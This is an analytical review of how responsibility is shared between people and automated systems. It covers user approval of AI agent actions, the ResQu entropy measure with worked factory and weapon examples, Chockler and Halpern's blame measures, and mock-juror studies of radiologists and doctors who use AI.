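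The main evidence comparing how users review plans and individual commands is Anthropic's usage data, in which users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because they prefer a different approach, even if it contains no error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately.

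*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at intermediate steps with confirmation only at the end. Its 48 participants finished about 14% faster with intermediate confirmation, and 81% preferred it. Neither figure measures how much harm people prevented.

Live monitoring helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of web pages designed to manipulate users. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they became less aware of the manipulative designs.

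*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise an AI agent better when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, who were not software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action individually. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

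People who approved each action blocked 60% of the actions that went too far, and people who set rules blocked 40%. The rules mostly postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 81% of them. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group without rules. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them, but the experiment doesn't test this. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random.

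The 60% in Yan's study is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's, although both groups were deciding on single actions. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, which were written in plain language, and had reason to refuse more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. The wording of the requests, their number, and how rarely there was reason to refuse could each explain part of the gap, but neither study varied them separately.

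## How can the person's share in a decision be calculated?

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model bases a person's share in a decision on how well an observer could predict the person's choices from the system's output. The more predictable the choices, the smaller the share. A user who approves every command an agent proposes changes nothing, despite having the authority to stop it, and an inspector who presses Reject at every red light changes nothing either.

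### Entropy and the person's share

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. Imagine an observer trying to guess what the inspector will do with the next item. If the inspector rejects half of all items, the observer can only guess at random, and the entropy of the choice is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If the inspector rejects one item in ten, the observer will usually be right to guess Accept, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the inspector never rejects anything, the entropy is 0. The formula is:

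H(X) = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Here X is the inspector's choice, p(x) is the probability of each option, and Σ means summing over all the options. For the inspector who rejects one item in ten, the two options contribute 0.33 and 0.14, for a total of 0.47.

Now suppose the observer sees the light before guessing. The uncertainty that remains, on average, is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), where Y is the light's colour. The ResQu share is the proportion of the original uncertainty that remains:

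share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

This short form applies to a yes-or-no aid whose user makes the final decision. The general form replaces X with the action finally taken, and Y with everything the system holds, including its readings, analysis and selected action.

Suppose that the light turns red for 50 of 100 items, and that the inspector rejects 45 of those and 5 of the green-lit ones. The inspector rejects 50 items in all, so H(X) is 1 bit. An observer who sees the light still has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, so H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits and the share is 0.47. An analyst with a log of past decisions can get the same result from H(X,Y) − H(Y), the entropy of the four combinations of light and choice minus the entropy of the light, which here is 1.47 − 1. (In the report of their factory experiment, Douer and Meyer print the last term as H(X), which is a slip.)

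The table shows the share for other rates of agreement, again with equal numbers of red and green lights.

| How often the inspector follows the light | Share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

A share of 0.47 does not mean that the inspector made 47 of the 100 decisions. The inspector overruled the light only ten times, but an observer couldn't have known which ten.

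Douer and Meyer give the example of a weapon operator whose share in the decision is practically zero. The operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button whenever a light goes on. Each press authorises the weapon to fire, so the operator is in the loop. But the operator has no other information, and anyone who can see the light can predict the press.

The factory's two classifiers show how the share changes when the person does have evidence. The table assumes an inspector with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 who uses the best cutoffs for each light. The shares are Douer and Meyer's predictions for their experiment, and the other columns follow from the same assumptions.

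| Classifier | Red lights overruled | Green lights overruled | Inspector's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (d′ of 1) | 21% | 16% | 0.69 |
| Better (d′ of 2.3) | 2% | 1% | 0.12 |

The inspector has the same eyesight, duties and buttons in both rows. Their share falls because, with the better light, the item's length should change the decision in fewer cases.

### A weapon that needs an operator's decision

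Douer and Meyer first worked out the measure in detail for a weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or as something that only resembles one. One object in five is a target. The operator sees the classification, has independent evidence and decides whether to engage. Douer and Meyer calculated the operator's share for system and operator sensitivities each ranging from 0.6 to 3, assuming that the operator combines the evidence perfectly and values the outcomes as the system's designers do.

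| Sensitivity of the system compared with the operator | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| More than three times as high | Close to 0 |
| More than twice as high | Below 0.2 |
| Equal, and both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Equal, and both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Less than a third as high | Almost 1 |

When the operator and the system are equally poor, the operator's share is larger than when they are equally good, because a poor system adds so little that the operator has to rely on their own evidence.

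The share also rises when the operator and the designers have different preferences. When the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 0.1 if both use similar response criteria, but between 0.4 and 0.5 if one criterion is more than ten times the other. For example, a designer who fears missed targets might set the system to flag almost anything suspicious. An operator who is more worried about hitting civilians then learns less from each flag and depends more on their own weaker judgement. When the operator is three times as sensitive as the system, the difference in preferences hardly affects the share, because the operator relies little on the system.

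A larger share therefore doesn't always mean a better design. A manufacturer could raise the person's share by making the classifier less accurate or by building in preferences that differ from the operator's. Douer and Meyer acknowledge the conflict and say designers and regulators will have to decide case by case whether to give up some performance to keep people involved.

In the model, the operator has the same information and authority in the loop and on the loop, so a rational operator makes the same choices and has the same share in both. This result depends on leaving time out of the model, and Douer and Meyer list adding it as future work.

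### A control room where the share is zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of the factory's 30 milk containers is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. Flushing it ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can check first by walking to the container, climbing a ladder and opening the lid. This takes about 15 minutes and, if the container is empty, costs 750 shekels in lost production.

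Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day, so only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that, nine times out of ten, they could tell from memory whether a container was full. But even when the operator thinks the container is full, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. In that case, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore to flush after every alert, so the operator's choices are completely predictable and their share in the decision is 0.

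This result treats all the operator's memories as equally reliable. A full container lasts about four hours, so an operator who remembers filling it half an hour ago has much better evidence than usual. With these costs, checking is worthwhile if the chance of a false alert is above 13%. To reach that threshold, the memory would have to be about 580 times as likely with a full container as with an empty one, compared with nine times for the average memory. A clear memory of just having filled that container might be strong enough. Such cases would hardly change the average share, but they are the cases where the operator could save the milk.

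### Unpredictable choices and useful ones

An inspector who tosses a coin for every item has a share of 1, because seeing the light doesn't help an observer predict the coin. The inspector has also made the light useless. An inspector who always does the opposite of what the light indicates has a share of 0, because an observer who sees the light can predict every choice. Douer and Meyer write that when the share is 0, the outcomes would be the same without the person, but without this inspector every outcome would be reversed. For an inspector who rejects every item, the share is undefined, because both entropies are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero.

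A rational person who wanted to earn points would do none of these things, and Douer and Meyer assume such a person in the weapon model. But they also say that the general measure does not assume rationality, and they have applied it to the choices of real participants in the laboratory. The coin-tosser's result is reasonable if the share means only causal influence, since only the coin determined which items went to scrap. It is a bad result if the share is used, as Douer and Meyer propose, to measure how meaningful a person's involvement is. Their premise is only that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, so a person could have plenty of causal responsibility and no meaningful control.

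The measure can also give a low share to someone who does the whole job unaided. An inspector who is always right and never looks at the light has a share of only 0.55 beside the better classifier, because the light is usually right as well and so predicts most of the inspector's choices. Douer and Meyer describe the share as the person's *unique* contribution, and in that sense the result is fair, because the light would have sorted most of the items correctly anyway. But it contradicts their claim that the share approaches 1 whenever the person's sensitivity is many times the system's. Their proof assumes that a person who ignores the system makes choices that are statistically independent of its output, but two good judges of the same items will often agree even if neither knows what the other chose. The claim holds if the system becomes useless, but not if the person becomes perfect beside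 a useful system.

Another difficulty is deciding which of the system's values to include. The factory's classifier weighs each item before it sets the light. The general formula includes the weight, while the short one includes only the light's colour. Including the weight would lower the person's share, because the weight is more informative about the item than the colour is and so makes a competent inspector's choice easier to predict.

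The choice matters even more for AI agents. Suppose a user refuses 3% of an agent's requests, and an analyst records only that the agent asked for permission each time. The agent's recorded output is then always the same and can't help predict the user's decisions, so the user's share is 1. Yet the entropy of those decisions is only 0.19 bits, because the user nearly always approves. Reporting the entropy along with the share would show how little the decisions vary.

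The calculation assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time and that a long record represents them fairly. Learning and fatigue both break this assumption. Douer and Meyer reply that an analyst can often limit the calculation to a stable period, and should otherwise treat the result with caution and test how much it changes with different inputs. Their weapon model also assumes that the operator knows the system's error rates, but they suggest that designers can repeat the calculation for someone who underestimates the system or overestimates their own ability. They also say that a rough ratio of the person's and the system's sensitivities is often enough. That is reasonable when one is three times as sensitive as the other, but less so when they are close, because the share can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

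### Measuring one past decision

ResQu averages over many decisions, so it is of little use in judging the one that went wrong. An inspector with an average share of 0.12 may have followed the light on that item or overruled it for a good reason. Douer and Meyer therefore developed two measures for a single past event in which the person made the final choice. If the system acted alone, as when a car brakes in an emergency without the driver, Douer and Meyer set the person's share at zero.

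The information share measures how much the person's own evidence contributed to the best estimate available at the time. The reasonableness score measures how good the chosen action was, given that estimate.

Douer and Meyer's example is the one behind the three inspection stations described earlier, with a red light and a very short item. The system has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1.5. The inspector overrules the light and accepts the item, which turns out to be defective. (In the paper, the person "rejects" a signal as noise, which in the factory means accepting the item.)

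The calculation starts with the three estimates of the chance of a defect: 72% from the light alone, 1% from the length alone and 8% from both.

The next step is to find how far the combined estimate is from each of the other two. Douer and Meyer use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common. For distributions P and Q with the average M, it is:

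D(P, Q) = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost when one distribution is used in place of another. For P and M, it is the sum of P(x) × log₂[P(x) / M(x)] over the two possible states, defective and intact.

For the combined estimate and the light alone, the chances of a defect are 8% and 72%, and their average is 40%. The two divergences are 0.38 and 0.30 bits. Half of each adds up to 0.34, and the square root is 0.58. The same calculation for the combined estimate and the length alone gives a distance of 0.16. The information share is then:

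D(both, light) / [D(both, light) + D(both, length)] = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16)

With unrounded distances, this is 79%. The inspector supplied most of the information despite having the lower sensitivity, because this item happened to be extreme.

The reasonableness score also needs a value for each outcome. Either correct choice is worth 10 points, scrapping an intact item is worth −10, and accepting a defective one is worth −20. (Where the paper lists these values, it omits the last minus sign, but its calculations include it.) With an 8% chance of a defect, the expected values are:

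Reject the item: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

Accept the item: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

The score is e^(value of the chosen action) / e^(value of the best action). Accepting was the best action, so it scores 1, and rejecting would have scored almost 0. The inspector's decision was entirely reasonable, even though it lost 20 points.

### Changing what the inspector can see

The same item can produce very different results at other stations. The first two rows of the table below apply Douer and Meyer's formulas to the light-only and item-only stations. The last row adds a screen that shows the classifier's reading of the item's weight, which here is two standard deviations above the threshold for a red light.

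| What the inspector has | Chance of a defect | Value of rejecting | Value of accepting | Information share | Reasonableness of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 72% | 4.4 | −11.6 | 0 | Almost 0 |
| Length only | 1% | −9.8 | 9.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Red light and length | 8% | −8.4 | 7.6 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Red light, length and weight | 55% | 1.0 | −6.5 | 0.44 | Almost 0 |

With the item covered, the inspector contributes no information, and accepting the item goes against the only evidence available.

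In the last row, the item is just as short and the light is the same red, but the item's weight raises the chance of a defect from 8% to 55%. If the factory shows the person only the colour, they can therefore reasonably accept an item that the factory's own measurements give strong grounds to reject.

To use these measures after an accident, an investigator needs to know what was on the screen and what the person did, and even that may not be enough. Suppose the item was in plain view, but the inspector accepted it by habit without looking at it. Accepting scores 1 if the length counts as information the inspector had, but almost 0 if only the light counts. Douer and Meyer define the relevant information as what the person knew at the moment of the decision, so the lower score fits their definition better, but an investigator usually has no record of where the inspector was looking.

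The information share has a similar weakness because it assumes the person combined the evidence correctly. For that reason, Douer and Meyer present it as a benchmark. They added the reasonableness score partly because investigators usually know what a person did but not what probabilities they had in mind. The score depends only on the action, so it can still reward luck. An inspector who saw the light and the item but accepted on a coin toss would get the same score as one who accepted after weighing the evidence carefully.

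A more capable person doesn't always have a larger information share. Suppose an item is 1.5 standard deviations longer than the average intact one. If defective items are also 1.5 standard deviations longer on average, this length is about three times as common among defective items as among intact ones. If defective items average 3 standard deviations longer, the inspector has twice the sensitivity, but this item's length is exactly halfway between the two averages and gives no evidence either way.

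Douer and Meyer also warn that the information share can be misleading when both distances are small. If the light alone and the length alone would each have led to nearly the same estimate as the two together, the inspector's share could be low even though the inspector could have judged the item well without the light. They recommend reporting the two distances as well as the share.

### Problems with units and rare events

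The reasonableness score depends on the unit in which the analyst measures the payoffs. At the light-only station, accepting the item is worth 16 points less than rejecting it, so its score is e^(−16), which is almost 0. If each point stands for $1,000 and the analyst enters the same amounts in units of $10,000, the difference becomes 1.6 and the score rises to 0.20. In units of $100,000, the score is 0.85. Changing only the unit therefore moves the same decision's rating from indefensible to nearly as good as the best one.

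Changing the unit of the payoffs never changes which action is best, so it affects only scores below 1, which are supposed to show how bad a mistake was. Douer and Meyer chose the exponential formula so that a tiny advantage for one action would not make the other score as completely wrong, but they acknowledge that most scores still come out close to 0 or 1. In one of their intermediate cases, the worse action scores 0.78 and is worth only about a quarter of a point less than the better one, on a scale from −20 to 10. The published formula does not rescale the payoffs, but an analyst could fix the problem with units by first dividing them by a constant estimated from how strongly people respond to such differences in practice.

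Both measures also need the system's error rates. Douer and Meyer argue that rare malfunctions provide too few past cases for common statistical methods, but their own measures have much the same problem. They suggest applying the measures to UBS, the Swiss bank that failed to act on a warning from its internal systems before it reported losses of more than $2 billion from unauthorised trading in 2011. An analyst would need to know how often the system caught such trading, how often it raised false alarms, and how well employees could detect fraud without it. The paper gives none of these figures and does not attempt the calculation. Calculating scores for a range of plausible rates would be more honest than giving a single score, and might still be useful if the warning was worth investigating throughout the range.

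### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by how close the outcome came to depending on one person's action. An action that did not cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. Otherwise, the degree is:

1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, any of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any remaining supporter's vote could decide it, so N is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

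In the factory, the inspector's share depends on how the design combines the inspector's choice with the classifier's. The table applies the formula to a scrapped item that both rejected.

| Design | Inspector's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Only the inspector's button can scrap an item | 1 |
| Either the inspector or the classifier can scrap it | 1/2 |
| Both have to reject it | 1 |

Under the first design, an inspector who always follows the light has a ResQu share of 0 but still has a degree of 1, because the item would have escaped if the inspector had not pressed Reject. The degrees also don't have to add up to 1. Under the third design, for example, the classifier has a degree of 1 as well.

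Douer and Meyer object that this measure is deterministic and applies only to a known set of past actions, whereas a designer needs an average over uncertain future events. They also say that people and machines rarely act as complete substitutes or complements, since each affects what the other does. These are good reasons to prefer ResQu when choosing between designs, but weaker ones in an investigation, where the actions and the outcome are usually known. Douer and Meyer later developed their own single-event measures for such cases.

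The counterfactual measure also has some experimental support. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either a simple test of whether each player's action had changed the result or a rule based on how far each player's count was from the true number. This finding is about how people judge members of a group and may not extend to a person working with a machine.

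Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the degree of blame, takes account of what the person knew, so the objection that the measure is deterministic applies less to it. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

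For the inspector who accepts the very short item, this measure depends on what the screen shows. Accepting a defective item always has a degree of responsibility of 1, since rejecting it would have stopped it. The degree of blame for letting a defective item through is therefore the chance of a defect that the inspector should have estimated. That chance is 0.72 with the light alone, 0.01 with the length alone and 0.08 with both. This calculation needs no payoffs, so it avoids the problem with units, but it isn't enough to determine which choice was better. An inspector with both pieces of evidence who rejected an intact item would have a degree of blame of 0.92 for scrapping it. Comparing that with 0.08 for accepting a defective item still requires a judgement about how much worse it is to accept a defective item than to scrap an intact one.

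Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care less about what a person knew than about what they should have known. In their example, a doctor's treatment kills a patient because of a side effect the doctor had never heard of. The doctor may be fully responsible for the death in Chockler and Halpern's sense and have no blame, unless a competent doctor would have known about the side effect. For the inspector who never looked at the item in plain view, the degree of blame for letting a defect through is 0.72 based on what the inspector knew, but 0.08 based on what a careful inspector would have known. The second figure is lower because looking would have made the inspector more confident in the wrong decision.

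## Do people act and assign responsibility as the calculation predicts?

When an inspector with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 works with the better light, the calculation gives the inspector 12% of the responsibility, but it assumes that the inspector weighs the evidence perfectly. A real inspector may overrule the light more often and may misjudge their own contribution. Douer and Meyer therefore distinguish three kinds of responsibility. Theoretical responsibility is the share a perfectly rational person would have. Measured responsibility is the share calculated from what a person actually did. Subjective responsibility is people's questionnaire rating of how much the person contributed.

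### Sixty students and two lights

Sixty students took part in the first factory experiment. Half of them saw items whose lengths overlapped heavily (d′ = 1), and the other half had an easier task (d′ = 2.3). Each student inspected 100 items with the weaker light and 100 with the better one. The first 50 items with each light were mainly for practice.

| Student's d′ | Light's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share |
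|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model ranked the four pairings correctly, but its prediction was far off for the weaker students with the better light. They contributed almost four times the predicted share. They would have done better to copy the light and ignore the items, because their combined sensitivity with the light was 2.0, while the light alone had 2.3.

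The students' cutoffs explain how this happened. Suppose again that intact items average 10 cm and defective ones 11 cm. The best cutoff is then about 8.6 cm under a red light and 12.4 cm under a green one. The weaker students moved their cutoffs only about half as far, to roughly 9.5 cm and 11.5 cm if they adjusted equally in both directions. An inspector with those cutoffs would overrule the light about ten times in 100 items, instead of once or twice with the best cutoffs. About four of those ten decisions would correct the light's mistakes, and about six would add new ones.

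### A light that flags almost everything

The second experiment tested a less obvious prediction, that people should rely less on a light whose threshold suits someone else's priorities, even if it is just as sensitive. All 30 students had a d′ of 1, and both lights had a d′ of 2.3. One light used the same threshold as before. The other turned red for 99.6% of defective items but also for 65% of intact ones, so a red light was right only about half the time.

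| Light's threshold | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to the students' payoffs | 12% | 43% |
| Much lower | 73% | 85% |

The students did rely much less on the oversensitive light. They also repeated the earlier mistake with the other light. Their measured share was 43%, close to the previous 46%, so the first result was probably not peculiar to one group.

Douer and Meyer attribute the mistake to students overestimating their own ability. The students' ratings only partly support this. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the light with the suitable threshold 5.9 for telling items apart and themselves 4.1. They knew that the light was better, but may not have realised how rarely they should therefore overrule it. The radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight seem to have made a similar mistake.

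Across the two experiments, the predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, which Douer and Meyer present as evidence that the model describes real behaviour. But a correlation can be high even when predictions consistently overshoot, and here the measured share rose by only about 6 points for every 10-point rise in the predicted share. The model is therefore good at ranking designs, but it predicts behaviour poorly when the machine is much better than the person, which is the case that matters most as automation improves.

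### What people think they contributed

After using each light, the students rated three statements about their contribution, such as whether they could have done as well without the light. Their average ratings, on a scale where 7 means the most responsibility, followed the same order as the measured shares.

| Student's d′ | With the weaker light | With the better light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
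| 2.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contributions "quite accurately". The order of the ratings supports this, but their level can't be checked, because a rating of 2.5 doesn't correspond to any percentage. They rescaled the ratings and the measured shares to compare them. In the second experiment the rescaled averages were identical, but with only two conditions this happens whenever both averages change in the same direction.

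The students also seem to have judged their contribution largely by how good the light looked. In a statistical analysis of both experiments, their opinion of the light explained more of their ratings than their measured share did. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the researchers did not vary opinions of the light separately from its actual quality.

Another question was whether "a human remains responsible" when using the light, and the answers were higher, averaging between 4.0 and 5.9. Douer and Meyer treat these as judgements of another person and find that, after rescaling, they match the students' judgements of themselves. This is a poor comparison because the students may have read the question as being about role responsibility rather than contribution.

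### Watching someone else decide

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) compared the two points of view more directly, with 30 pairs of engineering students. In each pair, the actor inspected items with a d′ of 1 and used both lights, while the observer sat behind and could see the items, the lights, the actor's choices and the results. The actors' measured shares of responsibility were 81% with the weaker light and 49% with the better one. Both students then rated the actor's responsibility.

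| Who gave the rating | With the weaker light | With the better light |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The observers didn't assign more responsibility overall, but they saw less difference between the lights. When asked which light the actor had relied on more, the actors named the better one much more firmly than the observers did. The actors were biased too, rating the weaker light below themselves although it was exactly as good as they were.

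Douer and Meyer suggest that the observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities. They compare this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their personal qualities and neglect their circumstances. A simpler possibility is that the observers were unsure what the actor had relied on. When a long item arrives with a red light and the actor rejects it, the actor knows, at least roughly, whether they followed the item or the light, but the observer can't tell. An unsure observer would also give more similar ratings to the two lights, and the experiment can't separate uncertainty from bias.

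### Five opinions at a dairy

Douer and colleagues ran a small test outside the laboratory, at the Israeli cheese factory. According to the calculation, the factory's control-room operator should flush a container after every alert and has a 0 share of the responsibility. The researchers described three incidents to five employees: an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the finance chief.

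| Incident | Loss in shekels | Opinions of the operator's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The operator flushes a full container, which the absent shift manager had filled half an hour earlier | 10,000 | Low, according to the operator; high, according to the other four |
| A tired operator flushes a partly full container, filled some hours earlier | 2,000 | Low, according to the operator; partial, according to the supervisor and both managers; full, according to the production worker |
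| The operator doubts a correct alert and goes to check | 750 | Low, according to the operator and the quality manager; higher, according to the other three |

The employees' judgments of the right action were nearly the opposite of the calculated results. Most of them approved of the unnecessary check, and four of the five faulted the operator who followed the best policy and flushed the full container.

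They may have judged by the size of the loss, since three of them were more lenient when it fell from 10,000 to 2,000 shekels. But the alert was also more believable in the second incident, because more time had passed since someone filled the container, so either difference could explain the leniency.

The supervisor gave a different reason, that the operator could have called the shift manager before flushing. The calculation leaves out the evidence a call could have provided, because the only check it includes is a 15-minute trip up a ladder. A call would cost far less, but false alerts are so rare that calling before every flush would be worthwhile only if each call cost less than about 1.3 shekels. That would be hard to achieve with some 144 alerts a day. The supervisor's criticism is fair only if the operator had a particular reason to call, such as knowing that the shift manager had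 just been filling containers.

Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. The employees also had a personal interest in the matter, since the operator was judging someone who did the same job, and the production worker complained of the extra cleaning that such mistakes cause.

### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

Experiments with mock jurors are much larger and hold the harm constant. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues presented members of the public with a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 people) or a cancer (682 people). Each participant saw one of five versions of the lawsuit and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, from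 the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the percentages who sided against the radiologist.

| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned its false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and jurors learned its false discovery rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

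The false omission rate was 1%, so one in 100 of the scans the AI passed as normal had the abnormality. The false discovery rate was 50%, so half of the scans it flagged did not have it.

An AI that missed the abnormality made no significant difference to the radiologist's defence, but an AI that found it weakened the defence. The patient came to the same harm in every version, so the outcome can't explain this. Three other explanations remain. Jurors may have disapproved of the radiologist disagreeing with the AI. They may have thought that a radiologist who had seen a warning had more reason to look again. Or they may have taken the AI's success as proof that the abnormality was visible, whatever the radiologist knew at the time. A study could help separate these explanations by having some jurors judge a case in which the radiologist saw the AI's result only after signing the report. The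 late warning should not count against the radiologist, but it would still show that the abnormality could be found.

The effect of the error rates is also open to interpretation. Bernstein told Brown University that people may think AI "gets everything perfect" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn otherwise. This explanation fits the cases where the AI missed the bleed less well than those where it found it. Jurors who had assumed the AI was perfect should have found its agreement with the radiologist a slightly weaker excuse after learning that it sometimes misses bleeds, yet the share siding against the radiologist fell from 50% to 34%. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers also suggest that hearing about the AI's imperfection makes jurors more forgiving of human error in general.

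If jurors were weighing the AI's flag as evidence, they may have been too lenient. At a 50% false discovery rate, half of flagged patients have a bleed, which is a strong reason for a second look. Telling some jurors the rate is 5% and others that it is 50% could test the explanations, because only jurors who treat the flag as evidence should respond differently to the two numbers. The result also needs confirming in other illnesses. In the cancer case, the error rates moved opinion by only 6 or 7 points, and with about 136 people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

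### One reading or two

In a 2026 follow-up, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues kept the AI's answer the same and varied when the radiologist read the scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the study divided nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups. In both groups' cases, the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly called it normal. One radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and the other read it both before and after. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

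Both radiologists disagreed with the AI, and both patients suffered the same harm, so neither disagreement nor outcome explains the gap in jurors' judgments. Both radiologists had also seen the scan and the AI's flag by the time they decided, but they differed in how they had used that information. Jurors may have valued an independent first opinion or just a second look, and the design changed both together. A study could separate the two by comparing how jurors judge a radiologist who reads the scan once before and once after seeing the AI's answer with how they judge one who reads it twice afterward.

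According to the healthcare news outlet AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality. Both experiments concern missed abnormalities, so they don't show that following the AI is always safer for a radiologist. A jury might be just as severe with a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery.

### Doctors who reject treatment advice

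Studies of medical treatment can distinguish disagreeing with an AI from departing from ordinary practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a case in which an AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard treatment. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

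In this case, a doctor decided whether to give the standard dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Participants | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts nonstandard advice | Rejects nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
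| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, but the other statistics show what it should be.)

A doctor who rejects standard advice gives a nonstandard dose, and one who rejects nonstandard advice gives a standard dose. Averaging the right pairs of columns therefore separates the effect of agreeing with the AI from the effect of giving the standard dose. Agreeing with the AI added about 0.4 points among US adults, 0.5 among German physicians and 0.2 among German adults. Giving the standard dose added about 0.3 among US adults, 0.2 among German physicians and 0.3 among German adults, although the physicians' result could be chance. Participants thus gave some credit for agreement even after allowing for ordinary practice. It remains unclear whether they disliked disagreement itself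 or thought the AI's advice was evidence the doctor should have heeded.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that participants judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice to be equally reasonable. Their test for equality was lenient, since a difference of about 0.8 points would still have counted as equal, and they treat a smaller gap of 0.71 as important when US adults judged standard advice. The confidence intervals are more informative, limiting any advantage for accepting nonstandard advice to about a third of a point among US adults but two-thirds of a point among the physicians.

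The ratings are also limited evidence of how a jury would decide. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole thought even the least popular decision was defensible. Real juries can't exclude inattentive members, but the analysis excluded nearly half of the US respondents because they did not finish or failed attention checks.

### Drivers and supervisors

Outside medicine, several experiments suggest that people consider what someone could reasonably have done. In one part of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people each read six stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. They blamed both human and machine drivers less in complex situations than in simple ones, and they blamed machines more than people. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, did not find that people blamed machines more in two experiments on driving,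 medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm. In a third experiment, they blamed one agent less when they blamed the other more. The ResQu calculation differs because somebody else's mistake does not by itself change a person's share.

People are less careful about what a supervisor could have known. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible, more deserving of punishment, and more aware of what the AI was doing than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They may have assumed that someone whose job is to supervise has the information to do it, which would be wrong for the inspector whose items are under a cover.

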